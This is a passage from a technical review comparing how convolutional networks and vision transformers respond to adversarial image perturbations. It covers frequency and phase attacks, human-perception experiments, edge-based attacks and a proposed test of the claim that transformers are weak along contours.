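Benz and colleagues also ran ordinary attacks on the same models. With 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.3 grey levels, ResNet-50 misclassified 86.3% of images and ViT-B/16 63.6%. At one full grey level, they misclassified 99.5% and 97.5%. At 0.1 levels, the attack added less error to a ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet (24 points, from 20.8% to 44.9%) than to ResNet-50 (29 points, from 7.0% to 35.8%). The ViT's higher final error therefore does not show a reversal, although Benz and colleagues report that the order could reverse at this budget.

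### Repeated stripes and shift invariance

To find out why convolutional networks might be easier to fool, Benz and colleagues built a task with two classes and one image in each. Both images are 224 pixels wide and show a black stripe in the centre of a grey background, vertical in one and horizontal in the other. They trained a convolutional network, a ViT and a fully connected network, in which every unit of a layer has its own weight for every input. Each network had between 4.5 and 5 million weights.

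Benz and colleagues then used Carlini–Wagner and DDN, two attacks that look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The table gives the $L_2$ norm of the changes the attacks found. A larger norm means a more robust network.

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Form of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 12.55 | 17.36 | Stripes repeated across the image |
| Fully connected | 25.06 | 25.39 | Mainly one stripe in the centre |
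| ViT | 27.82 | 59.99 | Square patches |

The perturbations for the convolutional and fully connected networks contained stripes in the direction of the opposite class. Benz and colleagues explain the difference between the networks by shift invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when a pattern moves. In a convolutional network, a filter that detects horizontal stripes responds to them at any height. If the network then adds up or averages the responses, a stripe has the same effect on the output wherever it is. The fully connected network had only received stripes in the centre, so nothing in its training taught it to respond to them elsewhere.

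A linear example shows why this could help an attacker. Suppose a stripe detector has weights $w$ and the attacker needs to raise its total response by $s$. If only one position counts, the smallest change has an $L_2$ norm of $s/\|w\|$. If $K$ separate positions count equally, the attacker can place a stripe with $1/K$ of the strength at each of them, and the norm of the whole change is

$$\sqrt{K}\cdot\frac{s}{K\,\|w\|} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{K}\,\|w\|}.$$

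With four positions, the attacker needs a change only half as large. A real network may ignore very faint stripes, because its ReLUs can cut off small responses.

The square patches in the ViT's perturbation probably come from how it divides its input. Benz and colleagues found a similar grid in universal perturbations for ViTs trained on real photographs, so the pattern also occurs outside the small task.

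The norms are less reliable because they come from only two images, and DDN's result for the ViT is more than twice Carlini–Wagner's, so at least one attack was far from finding the smallest change. Benz and colleagues call the link between shift invariance and vulnerability vague and say it needs more work. Isotropic ConvNeXt also applies the same filters across its whole grid of patches, yet it was almost as robust as ViT-S after adversarial training, so any disadvantage from shift invariance was small in that case.

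### Attacking magnitude and phase directly

If ordinary attacks mostly change high frequencies, they may make ViTs look more robust than they are. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, therefore designed an attack that can change an image's magnitudes, its phases or its pixel values. With $A$ for the magnitudes of the original image $X$, the attacked image is

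$$X' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big\{(A \odot \delta_{\text{mag}})\,e^{i(\phi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\big\} + \delta_{\text{pixel}},$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts the waves back into pixels. The main experiments change only one of the three $\delta$s at a time. The attack minimises

$$\lambda\,L_2(X',X) - \mathrm{CE}\big(f(X'),y\big),$$

in which CE is the cross-entropy of the classifier $f$ and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the change smaller. Kim and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 1 to a million and measured the size of the change by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A higher PSNR means a fainter change. At 40 decibels the typical change to a pixel value is about 2.6 grey levels, and at 50 decibels it is about 0.8.

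Attacks that changed pixel values worked best against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, while attacks that changed phases worked best against ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. The phase attack also worked best against DeiT-S, except in the version that had learned from a convolutional network's outputs, which behaved more like the ResNets.

The ranking of the models changed with both the type and the strength of the attack:

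- When the changes were strong enough to succeed often, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes, but less robust to magnitude and phase changes.
- Above about 45 to 50 decibels, the ViTs and DeiT-S were about as robust as the ResNets to magnitude and phase changes. All the transformers were more robust to pixel changes.

These were published models with different training recipes, but Kim and colleagues found similar trends among models trained only on ImageNet.

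A perfect pixel attack would always do at least as well as the phase attack, because it could produce any image that the phase attack produces and both attacks minimise the same quantity. When the phase attack did better against a ViT, the pixel attack must therefore have missed a perturbation it could have found. This agrees with the early comparisons, in which part of the transformers' apparent lead came from weak attacks.

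Kim and colleagues offer a related explanation. They moved in small steps along the straight line from an original image to its attacked version and recorded how the features in the ViT's last layers changed. The features changed direction abruptly for pixel attacks but followed an almost straight path for phase attacks. Gradients are more useful where the direction changes little, which may be why the phase attack found better perturbations.

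They also limited the phase attack to one band. Against ViT-B, changing only the highest frequencies was the least effective option, and changing all frequencies was the most effective. Against ResNet-50, changing only the highest frequencies worked better than changing all of them. This difference between the models is consistent with the results of Shao and colleagues' filtered attacks. The ResNet-50 result also shows again that the attack was imperfect, because an attacker who may change every frequency can leave the low ones unchanged and so should do at least as well as one limited to the highest.

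### Do ViTs depend more on phase?

Kim and colleagues then combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another and recorded which photograph's class each model chose.

| Model | Class of the phase image | Class of the magnitude image | Another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.04% | 0.11% | 97.85% |
| ViT-B | 33.92% | 0.26% | 65.82% |

They conclude that phase matters to both architectures and matters more to transformers. The first claim is well supported. When a model chose one of the two original classes, it chose the phase image's class in 95% of cases for ResNet-50 and 99% for ViT-B. The models differed greatly in how often they chose neither class, which ResNet-50 almost always did. ResNet-50 may use phase as much as ViT-B does but fail when the magnitudes are wrong. ViT-B was also pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which may have helped it cope better with strange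 images.

Kim and colleagues also reduced all magnitudes by 90%, and ViT-B still classified 85.6% of images correctly. Multiplying every magnitude by 0.1 is the same as multiplying every pixel value by 0.1, which darkens the image but leaves its shapes and textures intact. The test therefore shows that ViT-B tolerates darkness, but it cannot show that the relative magnitudes are unimportant.

Phase determines where edges lie, so a dependence on phase would fit well with perturbations that follow contours. It would not show that ViTs recognise objects by their outlines, because phase also determines the position of every texture detail.

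### Later measurements of both architectures

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied low-pass filters to whole adversarial images. They tested four convolutional networks and three transformers on CIFAR-10, using PGD with a maximum perturbation of 8/255, and repeated the comparison with other attacks and two other small-image datasets.

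After a strong low-pass filter was applied, the convolutional networks classified adversarial images almost as accurately as clean ones. As the filter let more frequencies through, accuracy on adversarial images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. The transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones when only low frequencies remained. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks on convolutional networks work through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones.

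The filter removes part of the image as well as part of the perturbation, which complicates the comparison. The accuracy gap between filtered clean and filtered adversarial images cannot exceed the accuracy on filtered clean images, so it will be small if convolutional networks already fail on heavily blurred photographs, as Benz and colleagues' results suggest. In another test, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by exchanging frequency bands between clean and adversarial versions of the same image, but only for ResNet-18.

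In that test, the middle and high frequencies of the adversarial images did most of the damage to an ordinarily trained ResNet-18. After adversarial training, the low and middle frequencies did, as they had for the transformers. The frequencies that an attacker exploits in a convolutional network therefore depend on how it was trained. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that training affects ViTs too, with PGD perturbations more concentrated in the middle frequencies for an ordinarily trained ViT-B/16 than for an adversarially trained one.

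Luo measured which frequencies published ImageNet models use, without attacking them. The method divides the frequency range into eight bands and tests the model with every combination of bands present or absent. The importance of band $i$ is its Shapley value, an average of how much it adds to each combination $S$ of the other bands:

$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{1}{8}\binom{7}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

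Here $v(S)$ is the gain in the correct class's log-probability when the image contains only the bands in $S$, compared with an image with no bands.

On 200 images, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and another transformer, MaxViT-T, had similar profiles and used low frequencies more than most convolutional networks. This agrees with the earlier results, but EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks, was comparable to the transformers. The number of weights did not explain the differences.

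Luo also turned each profile into a single score that gives low frequencies more weight, and found that models with higher scores tended to make fewer errors under FGSM and PGD. Luo chose the weighting that best matched robustness, which weakens the correlation as evidence. Luo notes that low-frequency perturbations can fool networks without being visible, so a preference for low frequencies does not guarantee robustness.

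Networks with random weights showed no preference for any band. When Luo trained three convolutional networks on images with randomly changed labels, the networks used the bands more evenly as the share of wrong labels increased. A model's preference for certain frequencies therefore develops during training and depends on the data as well as the architecture.

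## Perturbations along contours: the experiment with human viewers

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) studied whether perturbations computed to fool neural networks also influence people. In a smaller part of the project, they compared convolutional and self-attention models. They analysed the perturbations they had made for this comparison and found that self-attention models tend to be fooled by changes along contours.

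### Four experiments on human judgement

In Experiment 1, 38 people saw each photograph for about a fifteenth of a second and chose between its true class and the class that the perturbation aimed for. The perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 32 grey levels. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the same perturbation was turned upside down, which keeps its strength but breaks its match with the image. Experiments 2 to 4 had no time limit, limited pixel changes to between 2 and 16 levels, and involved almost 400 people each. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph and picked the one that looked more like a given class, such as "cat". In Experiment 2 the photograph showed a cat, and one perturbation made the networks more confident of this while the other made them less so. In Experiment 3 the photograph showed something else, and one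 version had a perturbation towards "cat" while the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. In Experiment 4 one perturbation aimed at "cat" and the other at a different class, such as "truck", and participants picked the more cat-like image in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. In all three experiments, people were more likely than chance to choose the version that the networks scored higher for the class in question, even when pixel values changed by at most two levels.

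The effect on people was small. With a budget of two levels, participants in Experiment 4 made the choice the perturbation was designed to produce on 52% of trials. A neural network that was not used to compute the perturbations made that choice on 85.3%. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), two members of the team, report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

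Experiment 4 has the best control for visible distortion. If people had simply picked the more distorted image, they would have picked the same one whether the question was about cats or trucks. Their answers changed with the question, so the perturbations must have carried some information about the class.

### Two models with almost equal accuracy

To compare architectures, Veerabadran and colleagues built a convolutional ensemble and a self-attention ensemble, each a pair of networks whose logits they averaged. The convolutional ensemble combined a ResNet-101 and a ResNet-200 of the Big Transfer type, and the self-attention ensemble combined a ViT-L/16 and a ViT-B/32. All four networks were pre-trained on JFT-300M and then trained on ImageNet. The convolutional ensemble classified 86.3% of ImageNet images correctly and the self-attention ensemble 86.6%.

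ImageNet has 120 classes for breeds of dog alone, so the team combined its classes into familiar ones such as "dog" and "bottle". If $S_i$ is the ensemble's logit for ImageNet class $i$, the score for a combined class $c$ is

$$S_c = \log\sum_{i\in c} e^{S_i} - \log\sum_{j\notin c} e^{S_j}.$$

This is the logarithm of the odds that the image belongs to any of the classes in $c$. A perturbation towards "dog" therefore did not have to resemble a particular breed.

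The attack was a repeated form of FGSM that stays within the budget, much like PGD. People look at screens of different sizes from different distances and angles, so the perturbation had to survive such changes. At each step the team transformed the image at random before computing the gradient. They rotated it by up to 30 degrees, shrank it to as little as half its width and shifted it by up to a quarter of its width. For a target class $y$ and a random transformation $t$, the attack looks for the altered image $X'$ that achieves

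$$\max_{X'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(y \mid t(X'))\big] \quad\text{with}\quad \|X'-X\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

### Shown separately and side by side

The team first repeated Experiment 4 with pairs in which both images came from the same model. Participants made the choice the perturbation was designed to induce on 51.5% of trials with the convolutional model and 52.5% with the self-attention model. Both figures were reliably above 50%. The difference between them was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.062).

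In Experiment 5, each pair contained one image perturbed against the convolutional model and one perturbed against the self-attention model. Both perturbations aimed at the same class, with a budget of 16 levels, and 396 participants judged which image looked more like that class. They chose the self-attention model's image on about 61% of trials, a figure inferred from the 95% confidence interval of 10 to 13 percentage points above chance. Their average preference was 0.91 standard deviations above chance ($d = 0.91$, measured against the spread between participants).

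This preference is much larger than the separate results would suggest. If a perturbation adds some evidence for its target class, and the chance of choosing an image rises in proportion to its lead in evidence, then the separate results imply that this evidence is worth at most 1.5 percentage points for the convolutional model and 2.5 for the self-attention model. With the two images side by side, viewers should therefore choose the self-attention model's image on about 51% of trials, one point above chance, but they chose it on 61%. Stronger perturbations may explain part of the difference, because the bias in Experiments 2 to 4 grew with the perturbation budget. The photographs and target classes may also have differed.

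Another likely reason is that Experiment 5 lacks Experiment 4's control. Participants always judged the pair by the class that both perturbations aimed for. If one image contained faint but visible structure and the other something like noise, people may have picked the structured one whatever they were asked. Veerabadran and colleagues found no credible difference between the two sets of images in brightness or contrast, but images can match in both and still differ in visible structure. Their control for Experiment 3 showed that people's choices there did not follow perceived distortion, but this is less reassuring about Experiment 5, because both perturbations in Experiment 3 came from the same source.

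A simple follow-up would show people the same pairs of images and ask about an unrelated class. If both perturbations target "cat" and people also find the self-attention model's image more bottle-like, their preference for that image has little to do with how cat-like it looks.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers give a more general reason for caution. They reanalysed earlier data on images that fool convolutional networks and ran five experiments. They found that agreement between people and networks was much weaker and more variable than previously reported, and that it depended on the choice of images and the design of the experiment.

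### How the edge measure works

Veerabadran and colleagues looked at the perturbations and thought those from the self-attention model had more structure and lined up with edges in the photographs. They then measured the amount of edge structure automatically, in three steps.

The first step smooths the perturbation with a bilateral filter, which removes small fluctuations but keeps strong edges. In its standard form, the filter replaces the value $\delta(p)$ at each position $p$ with a weighted average of the values around it:

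$$B(p) = \frac{1}{W_p}\sum_q \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\delta(p)-\delta(q))^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\right)\delta(q),$$

where $W_p$ is the sum of the weights. A neighbour counts for less if it is far away or has a very different value. With $\sigma_r$ set to 4 grey levels, a neighbour that differs by 2 levels keeps 88% of its weight, while one that differs by 16 keeps 0.03%. Small differences therefore blend together, and a large step between two even areas stays sharp.

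The second step applies the Canny edge detector. It computes how steeply the values change at each position and keeps only the positions where the change is steepest, which reduces each edge to a thin line. It then discards weak lines unless they connect to strong ones. The result is a map that marks which positions belong to an edge.

In the third step, the team counted the edge positions in the map and called the total the edge strength. The name is slightly misleading because the count measures the total length of the edges. Strengthening an edge that the detector already keeps does not increase the count.

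Perturbations from the self-attention model had higher edge strength than those from the convolutional model, by 0.68 standard deviations across more than 400 image pairs. If edge strength is normally distributed, the self-attention model's perturbation has the higher edge strength in about 68% of pairs.

People's preference within a pair also followed the difference in edge strength, but only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.25). Squaring the correlation gives 0.026, so differences in edge strength account for under 3% of the variation in ranked preferences. The measure of edge strength may be too crude to capture the structure that people responded to, or people may have responded mostly to something else.

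The edge measure also cannot show that the perturbations follow contours, because it doesn't use the original photograph. Sliding a perturbation 50 pixels to the left, with wraparound, would barely change its edge strength but would destroy any match with the photograph's contours. The evidence for alignment is therefore the team's visual impression. The team could test for alignment by counting how many edge positions in the perturbation lie within two or three pixels of an edge in the photograph, then repeating the count after sliding the perturbation. If the perturbations follow contours, the first count should be higher.

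### Other possible sources of the structure

Perturbations are concentrated on and around objects for both kinds of network. Bhojanapalli and colleagues published pictures of PGD perturbations for two ViTs and two ResNets, all pre-trained on JFT-300M, as were the networks in the human experiments. In every model, the changes were largest around the foreground objects. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also describes perturbations concentrated on the main object, such as a goose or a dog, for both convolutional networks and plain ViTs. An object's outline lies where these changes are largest, so perturbations from either architecture should overlap somewhat with contours.

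The ViTs' perturbations had visible patch boundaries, while the ResNets' had little spatial order. The Canny detector would count a sharp change at a patch boundary as an edge, so a perturbation could have a high edge strength without following anything in the photograph. In the 384-pixel images used in Experiment 5, the boundaries between 16-pixel patches have a total length of 17,664 pixels.

The random transformations in the attack probably weakened this effect. The patch grid stays fixed while the image rotates, shrinks and moves, so the patch boundaries fall on different parts of the image at each step and their traces should partly average out. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used no such transformations, so the grid may have been less visible in Experiment 5 than in their pictures. Even if the grid lines average out, a network that processes the image in large blocks may still produce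 coarser patterns.

In *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) computed the frequency below which half of each perturbation's energy lies. Among published ImageNet models, this frequency was highest for convolutional networks, lower for ViTs, and in between for models that combine convolution with self-attention. Perturbations for ViTs with 32-pixel patches had more energy at low frequencies than those for ViTs with 16-pixel or 8-pixel patches.

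The bilateral filter may turn such a difference in frequency into a difference in edge strength. It can smooth away much of a perturbation that resembles fine noise, leaving few edges to count. In a coarser perturbation, pixel values rise or fall together across larger areas, and the borders of those areas remain after filtering. The self-attention model could therefore score higher because its perturbations are coarser, even if neither model is particularly weak along contours. Half of its ensemble was a ViT with 32-pixel patches, which would increase the effect.

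Caro and colleagues attribute the high frequencies in attacks on convolutional networks to the networks' small filters, which are reused at every position. Brightness hardly changes across the small part of a low-frequency wave that a three-pixel-wide filter covers, so the filter cannot distinguish low frequencies precisely. To test which patterns different networks learn, they added a faint class-specific pattern, limited to low, medium or high frequencies, to the CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the accuracy of three-layer linear networks.

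| Filters | No added pattern | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, same at every position | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small, different at each position | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| As large as the image, same at every position | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |

All three networks learned the low-frequency pattern, but only the one with ordinary convolutions learned to use the other patterns well. This shows that architecture can influence which features a network learns, and shows it more directly than a picture of a perturbation does. However, these linear networks are far simpler than a ResNet, and the experiment concerns frequency rather than contours.

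### What the perturbations show about the models

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that self-attention models are more easily fooled by images "perturbed along contours or edges". They measured the structure of perturbations optimised against each model. None of their five experiments limited equally strong perturbations to edges and compared how many mistakes each model made, so their measurements don't fully support the conclusion.

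An attack looks for the most damaging perturbation, so its result reveals little about how much damage other perturbations would do. Suppose the attacker can use the perturbation budget for either a pattern along contours or fine noise, and the two choices raise the loss as follows.

| Model | Pattern along contours | Fine noise |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 6 | 8 |
| Self-attention | 5 | 3 |

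The attacker will use noise against the convolutional model and contours against the self-attention model. The perturbations will look just as the study describes, even though the contour pattern does more damage to the convolutional model than to the self-attention model. The example does show a relative difference, since the more effective pattern is not the same for both models. The study's evidence could support a relative claim like this if the perturbations really do follow contours.

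Veerabadran and colleagues also measured shape bias with Stylized-ImageNet, a set of images with altered textures. The self-attention model followed shape in 46.9% of decisions and the convolutional model in 41.7%, so both followed texture more often. The self-attention model was also more robust to image noise, which the team presumes is because it relies more on shape.

The higher shape bias fits the contour explanation, but the study did not test whether one causes the other. It compared only two models, so any two properties on which they differ would seem related. Patch size could also contribute to the difference in shape bias, because Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ViTs with 32-pixel patches classified more images by shape than those with 16-pixel patches.

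### One pair of models

The small p-values in Experiment 5 come from hundreds of participants and image pairs, so the results would probably hold for other people and other photographs if the same two ensembles produced the perturbations. The p-values are not evidence that the results would hold for other ResNets and ViTs, because the study used only one ensemble of each kind.

The ensembles shared their training data and had almost equal accuracy, which removes two common objections to comparing them. But they differed in size, patches, activation function and normalisation, any of which could affect the structure of a perturbation. Training may matter too. In Çağatan and colleagues' self-supervised models, which architecture was more robust depended on the training objective. A stronger study would use several models of each kind and treat the model, not the image or the participant, as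 the unit of comparison.

Veerabadran and colleagues think architecture explains only a small part of why people and networks respond to the same perturbations. Convolutional networks resemble the visual system in some ways, such as their local filters, while self-attention connects distant parts of the image in a way the visual system does not. Since perturbations from both models influenced people, the team argues that resemblance to the brain cannot be the main cause. They think people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, but they did not identify these patterns and reached this explanation largely by ruling out the alternative. It is still compatible with Experiment 5, because architecture could affect how strongly a network responds to such patterns without being the reason it responds to them.

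### Later experiments with people

No direct replication of Experiment 5 seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026. In related work, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used networks to generate images that people classify differently from one another, and found that people took longer over the images they disagreed about most. However, it studies variation between viewers and does not repeat the comparison between the two architectures.

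The closest later experiment is by Reznik and colleagues, who compared two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) with two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-L). All four were adversarially trained. For each pair of models, they searched for images that the two models confidently assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". The search adjusted the input of BigGAN, an image generator, instead of adding a small perturbation to a photograph. Sixty participants then chose between the two classes, and each of the 1,008 images received ten judgements.

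Each model agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of trials, which the researchers describe as chance performance. However, the design guarantees an average of about 50%, because the two models in a pair always predicted opposite classes and every human answer therefore agreed with exactly one of them. The narrow range shows that no model agreed with people clearly more often than the others, and in particular that the transformers had no advantage like the one in Experiment 5.

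A second analysis, which also considered how confident the models and participants were, found a weak positive match with people only for the two convolutional networks. This is the opposite of the preference in Experiment 5. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other adversarially trained models, which had not been used to make the images. These models agreed with individual participants on 67.3% of trials on average, while participants agreed with each other on 81.3%.

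These results give a reason to doubt that self-attention models in general are closer to human vision. They do not refute Experiment 5, because adversarial training changes which perturbations fool a network, the images were generated with no original to compare them to, and the analysis did not measure edges.

### A direct test

To test the contour claim, an experimenter would have to limit the attack to contours and compare it with an equally strong attack elsewhere. Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 at the positions the attacker may change and 0 everywhere else. The attacked image is

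$$x' = x + m \odot \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

One mask would cover a narrow band along the outlines of objects, and a control mask with the same number of pixels would cover areas away from the outlines. An edge detector is a poor way to find the outlines because it also marks fur, grass and other textures. Microsoft COCO, one source of the photographs in the human experiments, includes object outlines drawn by people.

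The control mask needs to match the contour mask in other respects. It should have similar local contrast and lie mostly on the same objects, since perturbations of both kinds of model gather on objects. It should also touch a similar number of ViT patches, because Fu and colleagues found that concentrating the same number of altered pixels in fewer patches can reverse the ranking of a ViT and a ResNet.

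The control is essential because one model may be easier to fool than another no matter which part of the image the attacker changes. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary* (2023) describes an attack that mainly alters the outer border of the image, which usually contains no important object. The attack succeeded on 95.2% of images on average while altering 32% of the content, and the ViT was more vulnerable than the six convolutional networks. A ViT that failed more often than a ResNet under a contour attack might therefore fail more often under any attack limited to part of the image.

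If $E$ is the error rate under attack, the quantity to measure is

$$D = \big(E^{\text{contour}}_{\text{attn}} - E^{\text{control}}_{\text{attn}}\big) - \big(E^{\text{contour}}_{\text{conv}} - E^{\text{control}}_{\text{conv}}\big).$$

If the contour claim is right, $D$ should be positive. Suppose the contour attack produces error rates of 60% in the self-attention model and 50% in the convolutional one, while the control attack produces 55% and 20%. Then $D$ is $(60 - 55) - (50 - 20) = -25$ points, so the convolutional model has the greater weakness specific to contours, even though the self-attention model makes more errors under the contour attack. The budget must keep all four error rates well away from 0% and 100%. Measuring the smallest successful budget for each image would remove the need to choose a single budget.

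The attack should optimise the perturbation inside the mask from the start, because cropping a finished whole-image perturbation to the mask would have the same weakness as filtering one by frequency. Using several different attacks would guard against one that happens to work badly on ViTs.

Isotropic ConvNeXt and ViT-S, which differ mainly in whether they use convolution or self-attention, would be good models to start with. The experimenter should train each several times with the same recipe. Shifting the photographs by a few pixels before the attack would show whether the result depends on where the contours fall in the patch grid.

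A positive $D$ would show that contours are a special weakness of the self-attention model, but not that convolutional networks are safe from such attacks. *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (2019) reports that attacking the edges of an image can also lower the accuracy of other vision models whose weights the attacker does not know.

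## Edge-based attacks on convolutional networks

Convolutional networks often fail when images are changed along edges, so this weakness is not limited to self-attention models. Several groups have tested such attacks, mostly on convolutional networks alone. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) tested one of the simplest, which applies an ordinary edge filter to a photograph and needs no information about the network.

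### Subtracting edges with a Sobel filter

Some methods for explaining a network's decision produce a map of the pixels that mattered most. These maps often look like edge maps of the photograph, and under certain conditions they equal the gradient that an attacker would use. Warnecke and Rieck therefore asked whether an edge map could replace the gradient in an attack.

They used the Sobel filter, a classic edge detector that consists of two 3×3 grids of weights. The first grid, $K_x$, has the weights 1, 2 and 1 in its top row, zeros in the middle row and the negatives of the top row at the bottom. It compares the pixels above a position with those below it. The second grid, $K_y$, has the same weights in columns instead of rows, so it compares the pixels on the left and right. The edge map combines the two outputs, and the attack adds or subtracts a multiple $\mu$ of the map:

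$$S(x) = \sqrt{(x * K_x)^2 + (x * K_y)^2}, \qquad x' = x \pm \mu\,S(x).$$

$S$ is zero in uniform areas of the photograph, so the attack leaves them unchanged. Subtracting the map, which darkens the edges in the photograph, worked slightly better than adding it.

Warnecke and Rieck attacked three convolutional networks, VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, using 5,000 ImageNet-style photographs. They tested no self-attention models. An attack counted as successful whenever it changed the network's prediction, even if the original prediction was wrong, so the success rates are not error rates.

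Most comparisons used a fixed image quality, a PSNR of 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 25 grey levels per pixel value. At that quality, the Sobel attack succeeded on 27% of images for VGG-13. It is weak compared with Benz and colleagues' PGD attack, which made ResNet-50 misclassify almost every image with changes of at most one grey level.

Random noise of the same PSNR did more damage than the Sobel attack to VGG-13, equal damage to ResNet-50 and slightly less to Inception-V3. Warnecke and Rieck advise caution about this comparison because the noise changes every pixel, while the Sobel attack changes only a small part of the image. But an equal PSNR means the total squared change is the same. The noise was also probably less effective than it could have been, because they subtracted only positive values and about 64% of its energy went into darkening the image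 uniformly. The Sobel results show that changing edges can fool convolutional networks, but not that edges are an especially weak point.

### A learned filter

Warnecke and Rieck then replaced the Sobel filter with one trained to cause errors. The attack adds a filtered copy of the photograph to the photograph itself, $x' = x + x * k$, and the filter $k$ maximises

$$\sum_{x} L\big(x + x * k,\, f(x)\big) - \lambda\,\|k\|_2^2.$$

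Here $f(x)$ is the network's original answer, $L$ is the loss, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the perturbation fainter. Each colour channel has its own filter, so the three 3×3 filters have only 27 weights in total. Training requires the network's gradients, but the trained filters can attack any new photograph in a single step.

The table gives the success rates at 20 decibels for different numbers of training images, as Warnecke and Rieck report them.

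| Network | 3×3 filter, 100 images | 3×3, 1,000 | 3×3, 3,000 | 5×5 filter, 100 images | 5×5, 1,000 | 5×5, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 56% | 75% | 80% | 77% | 92% | 94% |
| ResNet-50 | 18% | 46% | 51% | 50% | 69% | 68% |
| Inception-V3 | 10% | 32% | 31% | 28% | 45% | 48% |

(The paper's introduction credits the 3×3 filter with success rates of 45% to 94%, but that range matches the 5×5 filter.)

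The learned filter is much more effective than the Sobel filter, but it is no longer mainly an edge filter. The 3×3 filter for ResNet-50's first colour channel, scaled so that its largest weight has magnitude 1, has −1 in the centre, about 0.8 directly above, below, left and right of it, and about −0.53 in the corners.

Applying both filters to simple patterns with brightness values of 0 and 1 gives the following maximum responses. The two filters have different scales, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

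| Pattern | Sobel filter | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|
| Even area of brightness 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Horizontal or vertical edge | 4 | 0.4 |
| Diagonal edge | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 0 | 3.2 |

The Sobel filter responds strongly to edges and ignores the checkerboard, while the learned filter responds most strongly to the checkerboard. Training therefore shifted the attack from plain edges towards the finest detail. Photographs contain many edges and few perfect checkerboards, so the perturbation still includes some edges. Warnecke and Rieck found that some perturbations followed patterns in the photograph, such as those on a shirt, while others seemed randomly distributed.

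The wrong answers also suggest that texture matters. When a 5×5 filter was limited to fainter changes, at 30 decibels, 39% of the successful attacks made ResNet-50 answer "window screen", a fine wire mesh. At 20 decibels, the most common wrong answer was "swing", at 20%, so the effect depends on the strength of the filter.

Filters trained on one network also worked on the others. At 20 decibels, a 3×3 filter from another network achieved between 69% and 102% of the success rate of the target's own filter. With so few weights, a filter can hold little information specific to one model. It is unknown whether these filters would also work on a ViT.

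### Perturbations that gather on contours

Researchers had linked contours to attacks on convolutional networks well before the comparison with ViTs. In *FineFool*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2018) observed that perturbations from several gradient attacks gathered on the main object, especially along its contour. They suggest that convolutional layers filter out plain backgrounds and respond strongly to the detail around an object's outline, so the gradient is largest there. Their observation about contours comes from visual inspection, as does Veerabadran and colleagues' impression of the self-attention perturbations.

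Their attack, also called FineFool, tries to exploit the pattern. It multiplies the gradient at each pixel by a weight $W$:

$$\rho = W \odot \frac{\nabla_x J}{\|\nabla_x J\|_1},$$

where $J$ is the attack's loss. The weights come from the image and the output of an early convolutional layer. FineFool calls this weighting "attention", but it is part of the attack, and all three target networks are convolutional. The table gives white-box results on 5,000 ImageNet images.

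| Network | Attack | Success rate | Largest change | $L_2$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | PGD | 95.4% | 3.5 | 52.2 |
| ResNet-v2 | Carlini–Wagner | 97.0% | 2.7 | 48.9 |
| ResNet-v2 | FineFool | 97.3% | 2.6 | 46.7 |
| Inception-v3 | PGD | 96.0% | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| Inception-v3 | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| Inception-v3 | FineFool | 99.9% | 2.6 | 32.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | PGD | 95.7% | 3.5 | 45.3 |
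| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Carlini–Wagner | 99.7% | 3.0 | 36.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | FineFool | 99.8% | 2.7 | 36.9 |

FineFool did about as well as Carlini–Wagner with slightly smaller changes in most cases. The improvement is too small to be much evidence about contours, and FineFool's weights are not an edge map. Shuffling the weights across the image would have shown whether their position mattered.

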